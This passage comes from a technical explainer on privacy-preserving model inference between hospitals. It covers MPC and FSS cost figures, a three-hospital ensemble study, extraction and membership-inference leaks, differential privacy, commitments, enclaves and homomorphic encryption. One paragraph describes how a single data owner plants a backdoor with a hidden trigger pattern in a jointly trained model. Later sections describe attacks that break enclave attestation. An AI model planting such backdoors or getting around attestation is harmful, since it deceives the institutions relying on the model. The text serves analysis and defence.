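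The traffic for Llama2-7B also looks too high for the samples in the timing test. It is two and a half times that of Airavata. A 24-gigabit link would need 12.9 seconds to carry 38.6 gigabytes in one direction, which is longer than the whole run. The traffic figure covers the full test set, which may contain longer texts than the timing samples, or it may count both directions.

The traffic column covers only what the two machines send each other, not the dealer's keys. In tests for *FuseFSS*, the FSS compiler described in the last section, Sigma needed 146 gigabytes of keys to process 64 tokens with a model of this size. For 5,153 examples, the keys would total at least 750,000 gigabytes, nearly four times the online traffic.

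### From one machine to a slower network

*FuseFSS* also gives newer figures for BERT-base on a 128-token text. The online phase took 1.15 seconds, compared with 1.61 for Sigma on the same hardware, and each server sent 0.89 gigabytes instead of 1.06. The dealer took 1.08 seconds to make the keys for this one text. The keys total 13.7 gigabytes, compared with 18.1 for Sigma.

The servers spent only 0.13 seconds of the online phase on communication, so data moved at about 7 gigabytes per second. To estimate times on slower networks, the designers add the computing time, twice the traffic divided by the bandwidth, and the number of rounds times the delay. Their two projections imply about 1,116 rounds. The last row of the table uses that number to extend the estimate to the two hospitals.

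| Network | Computing | Sending | Waiting for rounds | *FuseFSS*, total | Sigma, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1.02 s | 0.13 s (with waiting) | – | 1.15 s | 1.61 s |
| 8 Gbit/s, 0.5 ms | 1.02 s | 1.8 s | 0.6 s | 3.4 s | 4.0 s |
| 3.2 Gbit/s, 4 ms | 1.02 s | 4.5 s | 4.5 s | 9.9 s | 11.1 s |
| 1 Gbit/s, 20 ms | 1.02 s | 14.3 s | 22.3 s | 37.6 s | 40.9 s |

The same computation takes more than 30 times as long between the hospitals as in the laboratory. The lead over Sigma shrinks from 29 to 8 percent, because most of the improvement was in computing time. The formula assumes that traffic in both directions shares the line's capacity. A line that carries both directions at full speed would save about 7 seconds.

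Sending the keys for one text over the same gigabit line takes another 109 seconds. A dealer could send them in advance, but an eight-hour night is only long enough to send keys for about 260 texts.

*FuseFSS* treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise, although its method also works with secret weights. Its traffic figures cannot include opening the masked weights, because each server sends 0.18 gigabytes for a text of 32 tokens, while the weights of BERT-base's linear layers would take about 0.7 gigabytes in 64-bit shares. A hospital that keeps its classifier secret has to add the traffic for opening the masked weights once.

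Attention makes traffic grow faster than text length. When the text grew 16-fold, from 32 to 512 tokens, the traffic per server grew 35-fold, to 6.3 gigabytes, and the online time rose from 0.55 to 5.3 seconds. The private state-space model by Zhu and colleagues, which avoids attention and keeps the weights secret, took 77 minutes for 2,048 tokens on one GPU and 36 minutes on four.

### Systems without a dealer

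Total times are much longer without a dealer. *FuseFSS* also tests two such systems, BOLT and BumbleBee, on CPUs with 128-token texts. BOLT took five to six minutes for BERT and sent 58 gigabytes in total. BumbleBee took just under five minutes. According to the paper, the hardware and protocols differ too much for a fair comparison with its own system, but for two hospitals without a dealer, minutes are a more realistic guide than the 1.15 seconds above.

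Small image networks are much faster. *SecONNds*, which keeps the weights secret and needs no dealer, classifies a photograph with SqueezeNet in 2.8 seconds with a GPU and 3.6 seconds without one. The parties exchange 420 mebibytes (440 megabytes) in total, which would take up to 3.5 seconds to send over a gigabit line.

### Seven billion parameters and more

*Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) ran Llama2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, in 38 seconds. It ran Llama2-7B in 23 seconds and GPT-2 in 1.5 seconds. According to Das and colleagues, Llama2-13B was the largest model that any conventional cryptographic system had run by mid-2026.

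The next table gives figures that Das and colleagues collected for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and their estimates for a 70-billion-parameter model. NEXUS uses only homomorphic encryption, so the user and the server exchange messages only at the start and the end. A pass is one run through the network, which produces one new token.

| System | What the time covers | Time per token, 7–13 billion | Traffic per token | Estimated time, 70 billion |
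|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, two parties and a dealer | Online phase, GPUs | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s, plus 1.4 TB of keys |
| PUMA, three parties | Whole protocol, 20 Gbit/s | 164 s | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee, two parties | Whole protocol, CPUs | 832 s | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS, batches of 32 | Average per query, four GPUs | 52 s | – | 7.6 minutes |
| NEXUS, one query | One query, four GPUs | 28 minutes | – | 4 hours |

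Sigma looks fastest, but its time excludes the keys. Delivering these 1.4 terabytes at 9.4 gigabits per second would take about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the online phase. The estimates for 70 billion parameters assume that costs grow regularly with model size. Das and colleagues found that other plausible growth rates left the order of magnitude unchanged. An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model needs tens of milliseconds per token on an ordinary GPU server.

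*FuseFSS* gives the newest of these figures for its kind of system. For 64 tokens, its protocol took 8.9 seconds online on LLaMA-7B and needed 134 gigabytes of keys. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, it took 10.6 seconds and needed 160 gigabytes. Sigma took 10.9 and 12.5 seconds for the same models on the same hardware. Sigma's own 2024 figure for a 7-billion-parameter model was 23 seconds, so the test conditions changed the time more than the new protocol did.

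These times are for a single pass, and generating text takes one pass per token. If every pass matches the table, a 200-token summary of a patient's record would take 77 minutes and use 51 terabytes of keys with Sigma's figures for a 7-billion-parameter model. With BumbleBee it would take 46 hours. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) reports that a secure pass over several tokens takes about as long as a pass over one, and uses a public model to help speed up the private one.

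The largest private models are still far smaller than those in ordinary use. The record rose from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, then stopped rising, while public models passed a trillion. Two newer systems ran larger models, but one used a 16.4-billion-parameter model that uses only about 2.8 billion parameters for each token, and the other encrypted only part of the computation for a 70-billion-parameter model.

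### Linear and non-linear layers

In the 2022 test of BERT-base with CrypTen, the matrix products caused only about 5 percent of the communication time. Better protocols have since reduced the share taken by the non-linear functions. Softmax, GELU, normalization and rescaling together take 56 percent of the online time and 54 percent of the traffic for BERT-base in Sigma, and 42 and 45 percent in FuseFSS. Rescaling is now the slowest of the four, at 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.16 for softmax and 0.04 for GELU.

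These functions also take a smaller share of the online time in larger models. By the same measurements, their share in *FuseFSS* is 55 percent for the smallest BERT, 42 percent for BERT-base and 36 percent for GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters. This helps explain why faster non-linear functions sped up BERT-base by a factor of 1.4 but LLaMA-7B by at most 1.22.

Faster hardware shortens the computation but not the communication. Pentyala and colleagues measured both on a gigabit connection. In batches of 16, computation took 57 of the 68 milliseconds per prediction. In batches of 1,024, it took 0.9 of 9.5 milliseconds, and almost all the rest was spent sending data for comparisons, so a faster GPU would barely help.

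Gupta and colleagues found that when non-linear layers run on GPUs, most of the time goes to communication and to moving keys from main memory to the GPU. They therefore reduced the data by having the GPU compute more. For example, they halved the number of one type of key in GELU by evaluating the remaining key twice. The extra computation added almost no time because the GPU would otherwise have been idle.

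With a long network delay, the non-linear layers again take a larger share of the running time. Each of BERT-base's 12 layers has six matrix products in sequence, and these account for about 72 of the 1,116 rounds. Nearly all the other rounds come from the non-linear functions and rescaling. On the gigabit line with a 20-millisecond delay, these operations would therefore take at least 27 of the 37.6 seconds, about 72 percent, compared with 42 percent in the laboratory.

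Batching would spread the waiting time over many texts, but with FSS the size of the keys limits the size of the batch. BERT-base needs 137 gigabytes of keys for ten texts of 128 tokens, more than the memory of most single GPUs. The servers could load the keys in pieces, as in the LLaMA tests, but then they would have to move all the keys to the GPU during the online phase.

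## Using it between institutions

A hospital that accepts these running times still has to decide which results to reveal at the end, whom to trust to supply the randomness, and how to check that the other institutions used their real models and scans. All three questions come up in the study by Stephanie and colleagues, who tested the hospital example on real images.

### One evaluation from start to finish

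The study simulates three hospitals with different image classifiers: AlexNet, ResNet18 and a third network called Net. The hospitals want to combine the classifiers into an ensemble that averages their class probabilities, giving more weight to the better classifiers. To set the weights, they need to know how well each classifier performs on the other hospitals' scans.

1. Each hospital trains its own classifier on its own scans.
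2. The model owner splits its classifier's weights into arithmetic shares, one for each hospital. The other hospitals do the same with their scans, but they send the labels (the correct diagnoses) unprotected.
3. The three hospitals compute the network together on arithmetic and binary shares, with a trusted third party as the dealer.
4. The hospitals send their shares of the class probabilities to the model owner, which opens them.
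5. The model owner passes the probabilities and labels on to a blockchain, a shared log open to all three hospitals. Its nodes try many combinations of ensemble weights, keep the one with the most correct predictions, and check each other's result.

The main test used images of colon tissue in nine classes. The table gives the accuracy on 10,004 test images.

| Training | AlexNet | Net | ResNet18 | All three designs |
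|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 88.56% | 86.5% | 96.10% | – |
| Federated: participants train locally and average their weights | 84.70% | 82.4% | 90.4% | – |
| Ensemble | 86.14% | 83.60% | 92.61% | 91.37% |

The mixed ensemble is one point better than the best federated model and almost five points worse than a ResNet18 trained on all the data. Stephanie and colleagues' own ensemble of three ResNet18s did better than the mixed one, although they conclude that combining different designs gives better accuracy. The main advantage of mixing is that each hospital can keep its existing design.

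Their second dataset, images of breast tumours, adds little. The mixed ensemble reached 86.32 percent and the best federated model 85.82 percent, a difference of five images in a test set of 1,000. They give the dataset's size as 9,109 images, but their counts of benign and malignant images add up to 7,909.

Stephanie and colleagues ran everything on rented Amazon machines and timed the private inference, but they report neither the traffic nor the effect of network delay. Based on the counts in the earlier sections, ResNet18 needs about 490,000 ReLUs and 320,000 comparisons for max pooling to process a scan of 100×100 pixels. With three hospitals and 64-bit shares, each hospital would send an estimated 125 megabytes per scan. For the 7,180 scans used to set the ensemble weights, each would send 0.9 terabytes, which would take two hours on a gigabit line. That is acceptable for a test that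 the hospitals run a few times a year.

### What the opened numbers reveal

The shares protect the weights and the scans throughout, but step 5 gives every hospital every classifier's probabilities. Hospital B can therefore pair each of its own scans with the probabilities that A's classifier gave for it. B can train a copy of A's classifier on these pairs, just as distillation trains a small model on a large model's outputs.

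For simple models the copy can be exact. A logistic regression on 784 pixels computes p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))), so

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b.

Each query gives one linear equation in the 785 unknown numbers, so 785 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. Copying a deep network takes more queries. Wong, Torkamani and colleagues (2026), in *PrivaDE*, a system for valuing datasets before a sale, cite experiments in which copying a model typically took on the order of 10,000 queries. The hospital study opens 7,180 sets of probabilities for each classifier, which is close to that number.

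The probabilities can also show whether a particular record was in the training data, because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. For a cancer centre's classifier, this would reveal that a patient had been treated there. *PRICURE* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) tested such an attack by training 20 imitation models on similar data to learn how a model's probabilities differ between old and new examples. The attack was right 57.13 percent of the time on photographs of clothing and 61.18 percent on hospital records, where guessing gives 50. It recognised 96 percent of the hospital records that were in the training data, but only because it classed about 85 percent of all records as training data. The attack is weak on average, but it could still make confident guesses about unusual patients.

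The unprotected labels reveal diagnoses directly, although they arrive without names or readable scans. The protocol doesn't require sending them openly, and the hospitals could secret-share the labels as they do the scans.

None of this breaks the cryptography. MPC does not restrict what a party can deduce from the output, so the hospitals have to limit that themselves.

### Opening less

The hospitals can choose the ensemble weights without opening any probabilities. Each data owner shares its labels as one-hot vectors. Multiplying such a vector by a classifier's shared probabilities gives the probability of the correct class, still in shares. For each candidate set of weights, the hospitals then

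- add up the three classifiers' probabilities, multiplied by the public candidate weights, which takes no messages,
- check that the correct class scores at least as high as each of the other eight, and
- convert the resulting bit to an arithmetic share and add it up over all scans.

This gives a shared count of correct predictions for each candidate. The hospitals compare the counts and open only the winning weights. With eleven possible values for each weight, there are 1,331 candidates. Testing them on 7,180 scans would require about 9 gigabytes of traffic per hospital, which takes 75 seconds on a gigabit line. That is short compared with the two hours needed to run ResNet18, so the study had little reason to open the probabilities.

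To evaluate a single classifier, the hospitals can open only its accuracy. Even that can reveal too much when the test set is small. With one scan, the accuracy shows whether the classifier got that scan right. A hospital could also learn the result for one scan by testing 500 others, then the same 500 plus that scan, and comparing the number of correct answers. The hospitals should therefore agree on a minimum test size and a maximum number of runs. Any hospital can enforce these limits by refusing to take part, because additive sharing requires every hospital to participate in the computation.

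Wong and colleagues also rely on a limited number of queries. Their method uses a small representative sample of a seller's dataset to compute a single score for how useful the data would be to a buyer's model. To save time, they run only the first part of the model under MPC and reveal the weights of its middle part to the seller. They expect the limit on queries to keep the seller from reconstructing the first part. The buyer sees the middle part's output for each sample, which they consider safe if images reconstructed from it are unrecognisable to the eye. This standard is weak for medical scans, because a blurred reconstruction may still show the diagnosis. The method takes under 15 minutes online for models with millions of parameters, but hospitals that want to hide the whole classifier could not use it.

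### Votes and noise

Another option is to open only the ensemble's final diagnosis. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) has every owner train a model locally and share it among the computing servers. Inside the MPC, the servers remove models with low accuracy on a common test set, run the rest on each new input, and take a majority vote. No server sees how any single model voted. By contrast, Jarin and Eshete send the models' outputs to a trusted aggregator, which combines them and adds noise. The aggregator could therefore build up the same kind of list that B had above.

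Chaudhari and colleagues add noise from a Laplace distribution to each class's vote count. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that replacing one owner's model with any other changes the probability of each possible outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. Replacing a model can move one vote from one class to another, which changes two counts by 1 each, so the noise has scale 2/ε.

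With only three hospitals, this does not work. At ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of 20, while no class can have more than three votes, so the answer would be almost random. Every answer also uses up some of the privacy protection. By the basic composition rule the ε values add up, so a thousand answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 100, which guarantees practically no privacy.

In the experiments by Jarin and Eshete, noise at ε = 0.1 cut the attack's success from 57.13 to 51.17 percent on the clothing photographs and from 61.18 to 52.1 percent on the hospital records, which is close to guessing. They also report that an ensemble of 50 models kept its accuracy of about 92 percent on handwritten digits at ε = 0.05. That is hard to reconcile with the rule above, which would call for noise of scale 40 on counts of at most 50, so that even a unanimous vote would win only about a third of the time.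 The noise in the experiment was probably weaker than the rule requires. If so, the real privacy protection was weaker than the stated ε values imply. The method was also slow, taking 772 seconds for one image with 50 model owners on an ordinary two-processor machine.

### Which model, and whose data?

As in the embedding lookup, MPC's protection against malicious parties covers the computation but not the choice of inputs. Hospital A could submit a better classifier than the one its doctors use, and B could submit scans picked to make A's classifier perform badly.

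False inputs do more damage when the parties train a model together. Chaudhari and colleagues showed that one owner out of 20 could plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's answer when an input contains a hidden pattern. The attack worked in every attempt. Ordinary accuracy tests do not detect the backdoor because the model behaves normally on inputs without the pattern.

A vote between separately trained models limits the damage. To change the result, an attacker must switch at least half as many votes as separate the two most popular answers. If 14 of 20 models vote for one diagnosis and 4 for another, four bad models cannot change the result. If three hospitals each supply one model, one bad model cannot overturn a unanimous vote but can decide a vote of two to one.

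To show which model ran, the model owner usually publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the owner cannot later claim that it belongs to different ones. Wong and colleagues have the model owner commit to its weights and the data owner to every data point and label. The secure computation checks the inputs against these codes and stops if they do not match. For the parts of the model that run outside the MPC, the parties supply zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a result is correct without revealing the secret numbers behind it. They can save time by proving only a random sample of the steps, but this lowers the chance of catching a cheat.

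In the system built by Stephanie and colleagues, each hospital records a hash of its classifier, a short fingerprint of the file, on its own private blockchain. But no step in the secure computation compares the secret-shared weights with that hash.

For ResNet18, adding the comparison takes roughly 16 billion AND gates, as many as classifying 80 scans. The network has about 11 million weights, at four bytes per weight, and SHA-256, a standard hash function, needs over 20,000 AND gates for every 64 bytes. The hospitals need to do the comparison only once per classifier if they keep the shares for later scans.

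A matching commitment proves that the same weights ran in every test, but not that doctors use those weights on the ward. To check that, someone such as a medical device regulator has to compare the published code with the installed software. A hospital that already has access to the installed classifier can do a rougher check itself by mixing in a few scans for which it knows the installed version's answers. Because the scans are secret-shared, the model owner cannot treat these differently.

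Commitments do not show that data is genuine either. In the design by Wong and colleagues, a data authority first signs a statement that the dataset is authentic. The hospital's imaging equipment or an outside laboratory could sign such a statement for scans. The guarantee then depends on whether the signer can be trusted.

### Who can be the dealer

A dealer who colludes with any one hospital can recover every weight and scan, so the hospitals should choose a body with no interest in their data and something to lose by cheating, such as a health ministry, a data protection authority or a university computing centre. A company that sells software to one of them is a worse choice.

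If all three hospitals rent servers from the same cloud company, as in the study's test setup, that company's machines hold every share, and using three legally separate parties protects the data from the company no better than using one. Each hospital should run its party on its own hardware or with a different provider, and the dealer should use yet another provider. Wong and colleagues use their trusted third party only in the setup before the main protocol, but it must still carry out that setup honestly.

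### Enclaves and homomorphic encryption

Institutions can run the whole model in an enclave or under homomorphic encryption instead of using MPC. The table compares what each hospital has to trust.

| Method | What each hospital trusts | What happens if that trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| MPC with a dealer | The dealer does not collude with any hospital | The dealer and one hospital can read everything |
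| MPC with replicated shares | No two of the three hospitals collude | Any two can read everything |
| Enclave | The chip's protection, the company running the machine, and the code inside | One attacker can read everything |
| Homomorphic encryption | The mathematics, and the model owner to run the right model | The data stay secret, but the answer may be wrong |

All of these methods release an output, so they all need the limits on outputs described above.

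### How far to trust an enclave

An enclave encrypts everything in the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the operator cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash of the running software. Each hospital checks this signed statement, called an attestation, against the program it agreed to before sending its weights or scans over an encrypted connection. The enclave returns the agreed result and shuts down.

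The main attraction of secure enclaves is speed, with a slowdown of 1 to 18 percent in the TRUCE tests. In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this approach with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. They ran GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset, using both as public stand-ins for confidential material (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The session took 28 minutes. The transfers and computation took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on and approving the code.

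The first use with real secrets came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a Gemini Flash Lite model with confidential prompts. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

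This assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals*. They also list three limitations of their test. Google had not rewritten all of its own code with open-source components, so the testers could not inspect everything that ran. Outsiders cannot rebuild the operating system and get an identical copy, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. Google was therefore the model owner, the cloud provider and part of the verification, which is a lot of trust to place in one of the two sides. Hospitals could avoid this by renting the enclave from a company that owns neither the models nor the scans. The paper cites a medical precedent, MLCommons' MedPerf platform, which has tested encrypted medical imaging models in an enclave on Google's cloud.

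Two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, have also broken the hardware protection, using a device plugged in between the memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor (2026)* traces both to the same weakness: current server chips encrypt identical data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can compare ciphertexts. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail can extract the keys that sign attestations, including keys that let an attacker bypass Nvidia's GPU protection. A machine could then pass attestation while processing the hospitals' data without protection. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media.

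These attacks need physical access, which is hard to get in a guarded data centre. The danger is greatest if one of the hospitals hosts the enclave, since its own staff can open the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. A hospital that relies on attestation should therefore refuse chips with known breaks of this kind.

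Mistakes in the software around an enclave can be just as damaging. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews two breaches at companies that sell enclave-based AI services. In one, the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. In the other, the enclave worked as designed, but an attacker got in through a flaw in the program inside it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software involved.

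Hospitals can combine the two approaches by running each MPC party inside its own enclave. A broken chip then exposes only one hospital's shares.

### Computing on encrypted scans

With homomorphic encryption, B encrypts its scan and sends it to A. A runs its classifier on the encrypted scan and returns an encrypted result that only B can read. The weights never leave A, and the two hospitals need no dealer or other third party. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, explains that unless someone breaks the encryption, the computer that runs the program learns nothing about the inputs, the outputs or any value in between. Google's HEIR, which converts ordinary programs into encrypted ones, can handle several small trained models.

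Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, still called existing systems far from practical deployment. On November 30, 2026, the company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted text. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, reports two tokens per second on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with the first token after at most five seconds. The MPC systems in the last section took 9 to 13 seconds per pass for models of similar size, not counting the dealer's keys, but they ran on fewer and older GPUs. Belfort recommends the preview only for test data, and for tasks such as summarizing documents rather than live conversation.

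Homomorphic encryption suits the hospitals' evaluation less well. B holds the key, so B sees the probabilities and can use them to copy A's classifier. To hide them, A can send its encrypted result to C, which adds its own classifier's encrypted probabilities and returns the sum, so B sees only the total. If the hospitals want A's accuracy instead, B has to decrypt it and could misreport it. B also cannot tell whether A ran the right classifier, or any classifier at all, unless A adds a proof like those Wong and colleagues use.
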